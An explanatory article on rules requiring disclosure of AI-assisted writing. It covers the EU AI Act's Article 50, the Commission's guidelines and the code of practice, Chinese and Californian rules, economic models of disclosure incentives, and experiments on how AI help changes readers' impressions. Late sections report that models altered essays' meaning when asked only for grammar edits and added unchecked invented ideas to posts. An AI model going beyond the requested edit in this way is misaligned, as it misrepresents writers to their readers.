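# Disclosure Rules for Messages Partly Written by AI

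## What the rules require when people write with AI

Disclosure rules for AI writing are laws, professional codes and publishers' policies that require someone to tell readers when an AI system helped produce a text. The duty may fall on the writer, the organisation that publishes the text, or the company that built the writing tool. The EU adopted the best-known rule, Article 50 of its Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2024, and it began to apply on 2 August 2026. China, several US states and many scientific publishers have their own rules. All these rules rest on the assumptions that readers will judge a text better if they know how it was produced and that writers will comply, neither of which is obviously true.

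The hard cases are messages to which both a person and an AI system contributed wording or substance. For example, a manager types three points and a chatbot turns them into an email to staff. A job applicant writes her own letter, then asks a chatbot for a warmer second paragraph. A town clerk has a chatbot draft a notice about roadworks, corrects the dates and posts it. Such text is AI-assisted text, or mixed text where the question is how much each contributed. In AI-generated text, the person contributed only the prompt, which is the instruction typed into the system.

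A provenance requirement is a rule that calls for a label, a mark or both to disclose AI's part in a message. A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a line above an article. A mark is a sign that only software can detect, either a watermark or signed metadata. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Signed metadata is information attached to a file under a digital signature.

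A label's effect on readers is a separate matter, which involves trust, belief and reliance. Suppose a health agency tells residents to boil their tap water. Residents trust the agency if they think it is honest and competent, believe the message if they accept that the water is unsafe, and rely on the message if they boil the water. They can easily do one without the others, so someone who thinks little of an agency that lets a chatbot write its warnings may still boil the water.

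### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

Article 50 divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is a person or organization that uses such a system professionally.

Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marking technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technology and cost allow. EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the wording in force since July 2026.

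The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) provide much of the article's practical meaning. The Commission, the EU's executive, adopted them on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the article means. The Commission says that human involvement does not remove the need for a mark, and that text with human and generated material side by side still counts as synthetic. The provider must also supply a means of detection, since a mark alone does not comply.

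Deployers must label text only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. An article comparing diets for a disease qualifies, and so does a listed company's report to investors. Fantasy novels do not, and neither do advertisements and product descriptions unless they make claims about something like health or sustainability.

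A deployer is exempt from the duty if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This human-review exception probably matters more for mixed text than anything else in the article.

The labelling rule applies only to deployers, and people who use AI in a purely personal capacity are not deployers. A student who has a chatbot write her homework therefore breaks no EU disclosure rule, though she may break her school's rules. Someone who earns a regular income from a newsletter is acting professionally and is a deployer. When staff write for an employer, the deployer is the employer, not the staff. A platform that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer either, though the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve any marks and labels already on the content.

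Article 50 also requires the disclosure to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people no later than when they first encounter the content. The Commission applies this to each reader separately, so later visitors must see the label even if earlier ones already did. A disclosure placed in terms of use or under layers of menus does not meet the standard, because readers can easily miss it. A mark cannot replace a label, because readers must be able to perceive the disclosure without a special tool.

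The dates differ for marks and labels. The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with no grace period. It depends on the date of publication, so a text generated in July 2026 needs a label if it was published in September but not if it was published in July. For marks, a late amendment to the Act gave some providers more time. The amendment is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended text, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, a deadline that has now passed.

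The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two, and EU institutions can be fined at most €750,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The EU's AI Office has a limited role, mainly where one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may file a complaint.

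### Editing, review and publication

Providers must mark text that their AI tools rewrite, but not text that receives only standard editing, which prepares an existing text for publication without generating new content. The Commission's examples of standard editing are spelling and grammar correction, formatting, minor stylistic polishing and machine translation. Summaries do not count as standard editing, nor does paraphrase that alters a text's style, structure and meaning. The rule applies to each output rather than to the tool as a whole. If a chatbot corrects the commas in one email and rewrites the next, only the rewritten email needs a mark, so the provider's software has to distinguish between the two as it works.

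The rules are unclear about a very common request, which is asking a chatbot to make a blunt email friendlier. This changes the tone but not the facts or their order. The Commission's definition of standard editing excludes material changes to "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style alone would seem to require a mark. But the Commission's own example of rewriting that needs a mark changes style, structure *and* meaning, and beyond that it asks for a case-by-case assessment. A cautious provider will mark the friendlier email, though a less cautious one could argue that it needs no mark.

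The exception for standard editing applies to the marking rule, but the labelling rule has no such exception. The Commission exempts machine translation from marking, for example, but it lists a translation that a person has reviewed among the texts that need no label because of that review. This seems to imply that a newspaper that posts an unreviewed machine translation of an article about an election must label it, even though the provider had no duty to mark it.

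Whether published text needs a label usually depends on how closely someone read it. The Commission wants a person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance deliberately, and at a minimum to check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses it in practice. Spell-checking, a quick approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough. The Commission also considers it insufficient for a second AI system to review an AI-written article and a human editor to then glance over the grammar.

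The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to change the substance of a text after the editor has approved it. The person or body with editorial responsibility must also have ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and their contact details must be easy for readers to find.

Under the exception, readers cannot tell from the page whether a journalist wrote an unlabelled article alone or an editor checked a chatbot's draft line by line. The EU evidently accepts this because a responsible human has vouched for the text, which the law treats as an adequate substitute for telling readers where the words came from. Research would be needed to find out whether readers agree.

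The labelling rule covers only published text, so it does not apply to most email. Text counts as published when an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people could read it, whether or not they pay. Messages in a small closed group on a messaging app, text on an internal company network, and letters between individuals, including professional letters, do not count. A consultant who has AI rework her advice to a client therefore does not have to label it under Article 50, however little of it she wrote.

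Article 50 separately requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission applies this to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing correspondence on someone's behalf. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and for whom it acts. One of the Commission's examples is an email from an agent with an AI label at the top. This duty does not apply when a person properly reviews the AI's reply and sends it as the main correspondent, so two recipients could get the same AI-written email, one with a notice and one without.

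### The code of practice and its icons

Article 50 does not specify how to mark a text or what a label should look like. Six independent experts, working with more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere, drew up a voluntary code to fill this gap, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, agreed a day later. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other firms must show that their own measures are good enough and can expect more questions.

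*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asks for two layers of marking wherever the format allows, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, such as text on a web page or in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark. The watermark applies only above 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly 150 English words, and many emails are shorter than that. Because watermarks in free-form text are less reliable than other marks, signatories may for now restrict the detection tool to verified experts such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. An ordinary person who receives a watermarked email may therefore be unable to detect the mark.

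The code comes with three free icons that deployers may use as labels. The basic icon has only the letters "AI", and the other two add the word "generated" or "modified". For published text, the icon can go, for example, above the text, near the headline or in a note at the beginning, and the deployer may choose to label only the part that AI wrote or altered.

The icons don't fit mixed text very well. The law firm Philip Lee explains that "AI generated" is for content with no human-created elements or human editorial control apart from prompting, while "AI modified" is for human-made content that someone has partly changed with AI. Neither description covers the town clerk, who edited a chatbot's draft, which is probably one of the most common ways to write with AI. The basic icon is the natural fallback. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes it as available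 whenever AI was involved in creating the text, but it is the least informative of the three.

User tests in several member states give some support to the longer versions. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with a word next to the letters did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The tests also covered trust and how authentic the content seemed. Bontcheva and colleagues report no result for trust and say the full study is still to be published. They say the label is meant to inform people of the content's artificial origin or the AI's role in altering it, not to tell them whether the content is trustworthy, though readers may judge its trustworthiness from the label anyway.

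The code and the law differ on the human-review exception. Article 50 allows the label to be dropped only if the text had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it, and the Commission calls these conditions cumulative. For its own purposes, the code defines "published text" as AI text that had no human review or editorial control *and* for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Taken literally, that leaves out a text that nobody read but for which a publisher is responsible, so a publisher who relied on this definition to drop the label would be making a mistake. The code also requires few records. Signatories outside the media need a policy that names the responsible person and outlines the staff and measures behind the review, but they need not document the review of any single text. An inspector checking whether somebody really read a particular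 notice may find only the policy.

### One health notice under the EU rules

In the boil-water example, a regional health agency gives a commercial chatbot its laboratory results and gets back a draft of about 300 words, which is long enough for a watermark. The chatbot's provider must mark the draft whatever the agency does afterwards, but the agency's own duty to label depends on what it does next.

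In the best case, an official who knows the subject checks the results, the list of streets and the boiling time, approves the notice and has it posted on the agency's website. The agency then does not have to label the notice. The Commission gives nearly this case as an example: a public official approves an AI-generated safety warning, and the civil protection agency is responsible for it. The Commission mentions only approval there, but it rejects cursory approval elsewhere, so the official must have read the notice.

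If the agency posts the draft unread, it must label the notice from the moment it goes up, for instance with the "AI generated" icon above the text. The duty applies because the website is open to everyone, public health is a matter of public interest, and nobody reviewed the draft. Accepting legal responsibility doesn't exempt the agency, because the exception also requires review.

Suppose instead that the official reviews and approves the draft, and a press officer then asks the chatbot to put it in plainer language. The exception no longer applies, so the agency must label the notice. Presumably the official could restore the exception by reading the new version, though the Commission doesn't spell this out. The rule matters because rewording can change the substance of a notice, for example by turning "boil for one minute" into "heat thoroughly". If the press officer had used AI only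 to correct a typo, the exception should still apply, because the Commission's rule concerns substantive changes. Likewise, the provider must add a new mark for the rewording but not for the typo correction.

Finally, a member of staff pastes the text into an email to one resident who asked about her street. The agency does not have to label the text, whether or not anyone reviewed it, because private correspondence is not publication. The mark may remain in the email, but she probably has no way to detect it. If the agency instead lets an AI agent answer her with no person involved, the separate rule on interactive systems applies, and she must be told that she is dealing with AI.

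Only the notice that nobody read carries a label, even if it matches the one the official approved word for word. So for this kind of text, the EU label in practice means that no one checked it, though the icon mentions only AI. Residents who see the icon can't know this unless they know the exception, and those who see no icon may wrongly conclude that a person wrote the notice.

### Rules outside the EU

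China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require explicit labels, which people can perceive, and implicit ones in a file's metadata. The company that offers the AI service must attach the visible label to the text. People who post the output online must declare it, and platforms must check the metadata and display a notice of their own. The company may give users a copy without the visible label if they ask for one and its user agreement makes the labelling duty clear, but it must then keep a log for at least six months. The measures contain no exception for human review. As written, they would require the health agency to declare its notice even after the official had checked every street name.

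California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, covers some private messages that the EU labelling rule does not. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI to communicate with a patient about their clinical information. A written message must open with a disclaimer that AI generated it and must explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as are any that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. If a receptionist forwards an AI-drafted email about a patient's test results without a nurse or doctor reading it, the email therefore needs a notice in California but not in the EU.

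Scientific publishers tend to be stricter than any of these legislators, except China's, about whether review removes the duty to disclose. Under the policy that Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, had in place in 2025, authors must document their use of a large language model in the methods section or another suitable part of the paper, even though they are responsible for the final text and the paper goes through peer review. They need not declare AI copy-editing that improves the readability, grammar or tone of text they wrote themselves. A scientist who asks a chatbot to make a blunt paragraph friendlier therefore has nothing to declare to the journal, but the chatbot's provider may well have to mark the result under the Commission's guidelines.

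## What theory predicts about senders and readers

In some markets a disclosure rule is unnecessary, because buyers assume the worst of sellers who stay quiet and sellers therefore volunteer the truth. Grossman (1981) worked out conditions for this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague or silent but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with at least one apple therefore does better by giving the true number.

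Economists call this result unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed it for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer's best policy, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", is to assume that any missing fact is unfavourable, and the salesman's best reply is to report everything.

If readers think less of AI-assisted text, senders who wrote without help want readers to know it. If unravelling worked, these senders would all say they had not used AI, readers would assume that everyone else had, and a label would add no information.

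### Why silence does not unravel for AI help

Both results require claims that buyers can check. Grossman limits his to statements that anyone can verify afterwards at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". But the recipient of a cover letter can't check how many of its sentences came from a chatbot. An applicant who falsely writes "I wrote every word of this myself" runs almost no risk, so honest applicants gain little by writing it. "I used AI" is easier to believe, since few people would make it up, but the reader still can't check how much the AI did.

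Watermarks can help confirm that an applicant used AI to write a letter, but not that she wrote it alone. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Anthropic said that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text, with no way for users to switch this off, and that a public detection interface would follow. Such a tool could confirm that a Claude model produced some of a letter, but if it found no watermark, the applicant might still have used an unmarked model or reworded the output. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) also points out that a watermark links a text to a model, which doesn't settle the authorship of something a person and a model made together.

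Partial disclosure is another problem with mixed text. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes how an uploader could gain credibility by admitting to removing a small object from an image while hiding that AI generated all of it. A writer could do the same by crediting a chatbot with "help with grammar" when it drafted half the text. The buyers in Grossman's model would not be fooled, because they assume the worst that a vague statement allows, but they can rely on the statement being true.

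Grossman concludes that buyers judge all sellers alike when nobody can check claims about quality. This is the "lemons" problem, named after bad used cars. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) applies it to hiring committees and journal editors, who may end up selecting people skilled at using AI over skilled researchers. Grossman's remedy is a warranty against something buyers can observe. Buyers can tell when a car breaks down, even though they can't inspect how well it was built. Similarly, residents can find out whether a boil-water notice listed the right streets, even if they can't find out who drafted it. The EU's human-review exception resembles a warranty because it requires somebody to take legal responsibility for the text, although it doesn't promise readers payment for mistakes.

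Unravelling may be incomplete even when claims can be checked. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Email readers rarely get such feedback on whether a message was AI-assisted. A fair test for AI writing would give human writers an easy way to prove that they worked alone. The theory would fail if many of them still offered no proof, or if readers thought as well of messages without proof as of messages with it.

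### When disclosure pays

Without unravelling, disclosure depends on rules and on the sender's conscience. For a sender who has used AI and cares only about the consequences, disclosure pays when

C < d × P

where C is the cost of disclosing, d is the chance that someone detects undisclosed AI use, and P is the penalty that follows. If disclosing costs 100 and the penalty is 500, the chance of detection must exceed 20%. A penalty of 5,000 would bring that down to 2%. Where there is no penalty, as with most private email, a purely self-interested sender never discloses. Much of C is the AI penalty, the fall in a reader's opinion of a sender or text on learning that AI was used. Its size is an empirical matter, and experiments with money at stake give the best measurements.

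The condition leaves out honesty and readers' suspicions. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, includes both in a formula for economists deciding whether to mention AI in a paper. The gain from disclosing is

b − (s/n)(1 − r)

Here b is the discomfort of withholding the truth, s is the reputational loss from being known as the person who used the AI, n is the number of authors, and r is the probability that readers already assign to AI use in a paper that doesn't mention it. A single author's reputational loss from disclosing is s(1 − r) rather than s, because readers already partly suspect her. If s is 100 and r is 50%, she loses 50 by disclosing, and a 10% chance of detection with a penalty of 500 would be enough to offset that loss.

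This formula predicts that larger teams should disclose more, because a joint statement such as "we used AI" doesn't identify who used it, so each author bears less of the stigma. However, when Fourie compared papers by the same economist, no team size had a disclosure rate significantly different from that of solo papers. This may be because a larger team also has more people who might object to disclosing, as Fourie mentions.

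Disclosure at computer science conferences seems to be only weak evidence against the simpler condition. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found AI statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, although enforcement was not strict. This would contradict the theory if the statements harmed the people making them, but one identical statement appeared in 95 submissions, and a stock sentence does its authors almost no harm. The researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often described disclosure as an "honour" system, and one would mention AI use only if it was "substantial". Stronger evidence against the condition would be specific, damaging admissions where nobody checks, or disclosure rates that don't change when detection or penalties increase.

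### A model of platform enforcement

Wu, Zhang and Mehra's *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this trade-off on a content platform such as YouTube. The platform first chooses whether to rely on its own detector to label AI content or to require creators to label it themselves and set a penalty p for those it catches hiding AI use. Each creator then makes one item by hand, with AI and a label, or with AI and no label. Finally, viewers decide how much to engage, which determines the revenue that the platform and the creator share.

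Handmade work has quality 1. AI work has quality v, which may be higher or lower, and is cheaper to make. Viewers value labelled AI work at only a fraction f of its quality, and f varies between creators: it might be low for personal essays and high for software tips. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers apply a further discount k and the creator also pays p. The detector is right with probability β. Rearranging the creator's payoffs shows that disclosing is at least as good as hiding when

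(1 − f)v ≤ β[(1 − fk)v + p]

The left side is the value a creator loses by adding a label. The right side is the chance of detection times everything the creator then loses, both in viewers' esteem and in formal penalties. This is the same condition as C < d × P, with reputational damage included in P. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with k at 0.8 and β at 0.6. Then, if AI work is as good as handmade work and there is no formal penalty, only creators with f above about 0.77 disclose. A creator with f of 0.5 discloses only if the penalty is at least 0.23, nearly a quarter of what a handmade item brings in.

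Creators' choices therefore depend on how much their viewers dislike AI. Those whose viewers dislike it most work by hand, those in the middle may use AI and hide it, and those whose viewers mind least use it and disclose it. The main result is that the platform profits from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. If AI work is poor, the requirement mostly discourages people from using it. If AI work is very good, labels make viewers undervalue it. As quality improves, the most profitable penalty falls from a level that stops all hiding to a lower one, and finally to zero. Requiring disclosure always reduces both the amount of unlabeled AI content and creators' total profit.

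If the model is right, platforms will lose interest in enforcing labels as AI improves, and any pressure would have to come from regulators. It would be evidence against the model if platforms voluntarily raised their penalties as AI improved, or if labels clustered among creators whose audiences most dislike AI.

Several of the model's assumptions fit written messages badly. It treats AI use as all or nothing, which leaves out the town clerk who corrects a chatbot's draft. Its detector is equally accurate on handmade and AI work, so at a β of 0.6 it wrongly flags 40% of handmade items. Wu and colleagues assume that appeals are free and always succeed, so these errors have no consequences. Without that assumption, a writer who hadn't used AI might still declare it, since a 40% chance of a 500 penalty is worse than a certain cost of 100. Perhaps most importantly, viewers in the model value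 undetected AI work at its full quality and never wonder why an item has no label.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Readers who do wonder can use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of AI use once they have seen that a label is missing. Suppose 40 of every 100 messages used AI and senders label 10% of those. Four messages carry labels and 96 don't. Of the 96, 36 used AI, so an unlabelled message has a 37.5% chance of having used it. If senders label 90%, only 4 of the 64 unlabelled messages used AI, or about 6%. In general, if a share a of messages used AI and senders label a share q of those, the chance is

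a(1 − q) / (1 − aq)

provided that nobody labels a message written without AI.

Implied human authorship is the inference, drawn from labels on other messages, that an unlabelled message was written without AI. With a base rate of 40% AI use, this is roughly correct if 90% of AI-assisted messages are labelled, because an unlabelled message then has only a 6% chance of involving AI. If only 10% are labelled, the chance is 37.5%, and a reader who still assumes 90% labelling will badly underestimate it. With no rule, the same reader could have used the 40% base rate and been nearly right. A rule that few people obey can therefore leave readers worse informed than no rule, which benefits the senders who broke it.

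High compliance also makes hiding AI use more attractive, because readers become less suspicious of unlabelled messages. If Fourie's s is 100 for a single author, the penalty is 500 and senders feel no guilt about hiding, a 12.5% chance of detection is enough to make disclosure worthwhile at 10% labelling. At 90% labelling, the chance must be almost 19%.

Even with perfect compliance in the EU, readers couldn't safely infer that an unlabelled text was written without AI. If 40 of 100 texts were AI-assisted and editors properly reviewed 30 of those, only 10 would need labels, and a third of the 90 unlabelled texts would still be AI-assisted.

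The closest precedent comes from warnings on false news. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) uses a Bayesian model to show that warnings on some headlines should raise belief in the rest, because readers can't tell whether a headline without a warning passed a check or was never checked. In an experiment with 5,271 Americans and 24 headlines, participants who saw warnings on some of the false headlines rated the others as more accurate than the control group did. In a second study, which asked 1,568 participants about sharing, adding "TRUE" tags to verified headlines removed the effect. The equivalent for AI would be a "written by a person" tag, which has the verification problem described above. Explaining the rules may not help much either, because *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect survives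 when researchers tell participants how the labelling works.

Some evidence conflicts with implied human authorship. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of news labels by Sietsema and others in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines online reviews in which readers suspect AI authorship of books that carry no label, so some readers don't assume that an unlabelled book was written by a person. A direct test would compare how people judge the same unlabelled messages when shown alone and when shown among labelled ones. If the judgements didn't differ, implied human authorship would be wrong.

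### Labels and persuasion

A label may also change how readers see the sender's motives. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn marketers' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. Coping can include going along with a sales pitch that suits the buyer's own goals, although advertising researchers usually take the model to mean that people resist a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them.

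The model fits an "advertisement" label better than an AI label, because readers can infer from the first that someone wants to sell them something, but from the second only how the text was made. Readers should therefore resist an AI-labelled message mainly when they see the AI as part of a tactic, for instance when they learn that a chatbot wrote a charity's heartfelt appeal. An AI-labelled boil-water notice should provoke little resistance of this kind, though residents might still doubt its accuracy.

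If AI labels work through persuasion knowledge, they should do more damage to a persuasive text than to a neutral one. If the damage were equal, or if labels lowered belief without making readers more aware of a persuasive motive, something else would be at work. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) compared one-sided with balanced texts about policy and found no statistically significant difference in the label's effect. That counts somewhat against the prediction, although the study could have missed a small difference.

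## Experiments where readers are not told about AI help

Most people who read an email or a post never learn whether AI helped to write it. If disclosure rules correct anything, it must be the effect of AI help on these readers. Researchers measure this effect with blind experiments, in which people judge human-written and AI-assisted texts without hearing anything about AI, so any difference in their judgements comes from the words. Measuring the effect of knowing about AI help takes a different experiment, in which everyone reads the same words and only the information about their origin varies. A labelled message combines both effects, because AI has changed its words and readers know that AI was involved.

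### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 UK adults write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Another 11,091 people rated paragraphs without being told whether AI had helped write them.

In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three propositions, for example that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph and wrote its own version. Writers edited that version until it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would rather use it or their own paragraph. The main analysis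 leaves out the 16% of cases in which they preferred their own, since they would probably never have sent the AI version.

Readers rated each paragraph and its author on 29 qualities, and AI help shifted all 29. Some of the shifts on the 100-point scales were:

| Quality as readers saw it | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
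| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |

Readers also judged writers with AI help to be more privileged. The odds that a reader placed a writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high with AI help as without it, and the odds for income were 4.4 times as high.

AI help made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, even though clearer paragraphs could have made them more accurate. The team measured accuracy by comparing the impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions. AI help also made writers look more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6.

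The distortion was smaller when the writer gave the AI a full paragraph, but it didn't disappear. Across the twenty qualities that readers rated out of 100, the average shift was 10.5 points when the AI had only the agreement rating, 10.2 when it had bullet points, 6.0 when it had a paragraph to "improve", and 4.8 when it had one to "rewrite". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only for grammar edits. The EU's marking rule exempts grammar correction on the assumption that it leaves the meaning alone, which this finding calls into question.

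The same paper found that people who relied heavily on AI wrote nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were answering, whereas Röttger's writers came across as more extreme. The tasks differed, and Röttger's writers had already committed to a position before the AI wrote anything. Still, it is unsafe to assume that AI always pushes opinions in one direction.

### Writers accept changes they say they dislike

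Writers in Röttger's study edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when researchers asked how acceptable various distortions would be, writers rated seeming clearer at 81 out of 100 on average and seeming more extreme at 35.

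Writers may not have known that AI could make their political opinions seem more extreme, so the team repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up warning. One version said that AI tends to do this. Writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a text. Neither the editing rate nor the preference for AI text changed significantly.

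In a further study with 769 writers, instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration either. The exaggeration fell by 55% when the model generated several versions and a second model, trained on the readers' ratings, picked the one closest to the writer's predicted stance. But the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%, probably because the chosen versions also made the writers seem less confident and less clear. A company that sells writing tools has little commercial reason to use this method.

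### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues' last two experiments tested whether these impressions affect what readers do and think. In the first, 802 new readers received 20p for each paragraph and decided how much to pass to its author, who would supposedly get three times the amount passed on and could send some back. Readers passed on 1.56p more when AI had helped. The same writers produced both the human and the AI-assisted paragraphs, so the extra trust was a response to the wording, not differences between writers. The experimenters had fixed the repayments in advance, so the game can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

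In the other experiment, 7,996 readers gave their views on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their views 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written paragraphs did.

Both effects were largest where AI had changed readers' impressions most. For the pairs of paragraphs with the least distortion, trust rose by 0.58p and persuasion did not rise significantly. For the pairs with the most, trust rose by 2.49p and persuasion by 2.87 points. Röttger and colleagues infer that the distortion caused these gains. They may be right, but they selected the pairs rather than assigning distortion at random. AI also changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, so any competent editor might have produced some of the gain. In all the pairs, the AI had worked from bullet points, so the results apply less clearly to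 people who ask a chatbot to polish a finished draft.

### Polished LinkedIn posts

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of polishing using six real posts from before 2020, when consumer chatbots didn't exist. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3, altered the posts using four prompts, which ranged from "Refine this post" to a request that also asked for an additional idea. The altered posts were on average 42% longer. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three altered posts, all without labels.

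On a five-point scale, AI alteration changed perceived trustworthiness by 0.016 points (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125). The change in perceived transparency was just as small. Money and ratings are different measures, but a crude conversion allows a comparison with Röttger's result. The 1.56p gain is about 8% of 20p, and 8% of the range of a five-point scale is about 0.3 points, well outside the interval. The 0.58p gain for the least distorted paragraphs converts to about 0.12 points, just inside it. The two studies are therefore compatible if light rewriting of competent prose has little effect on trust and drafting from notes has more.

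The average also combines prompts that had different effects. Posts to which the models added an idea scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness than posts they only refined. Readers could not tell that the model had invented the idea and that the human author had never checked it. The experiment used only six original posts, so the exact figures may not apply to other material.

### Readers rarely suspect AI

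Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague, and ChatGPT had written all four. Some participants read that Alex had written every word, some that a chatbot had generated the whole text, some that it could be either, and some read nothing about its origin. They then rated Alex on ten traits, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardised score.

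Participants gave an average score of 0.39 when they believed Alex had written the email and −0.94 when they believed the chatbot had. This difference is the AI penalty. Participants who were told nothing about who wrote the email gave an average of 0.43, statistically the same as for a human author. Those who were told it could be either gave 0.13.

These scores allow an estimate of how strongly people suspected AI. If an uncertain reader's impression is an average of the other two, weighted by the probability p of AI use, then

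p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

So participants who had just read that AI was possible behaved as though the chance was about one in five. By the same calculation, participants given no information behaved as though the chance was roughly zero, and the confidence interval extends only to about 6%.

Zhu and Molnar consider one in five too low, because 46% of their participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that is a share of people, not messages. Participants had done this on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, so one in five may be a fair guess about a single email. People who had received no reminder showed no suspicion at all, which is much harder to justify.

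The pair ran a second experiment seven months later with 654 people and different messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same, and that people who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect others of using it. Molnar writes in The Conversation that frequent users were only slightly more lenient when they learned that a sender had used AI. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the messages were written entirely by AI or entirely by a person, so the results don't show what people assume about text written partly by AI.

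Readers of everyday correspondence already seem to assume a human author, so labels can do little to strengthen that assumption. Labels could even weaken it by reminding readers that AI might have been used, as happened in the uncertain group.

Some readers do suspect that AI wrote what they are reading. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that 4.4% of 863 critical Amazon reviews accused the book under review of being AI-written. For books about generative AI, the figure was 35.1% (13 of 37). Gardening books came next at 5.7%, partly because reviewers had noticed authors who didn't seem to exist. The sample consists of low-star reviews, so the share of all readers with such suspicions is presumably smaller.

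### Asking readers to spot AI text

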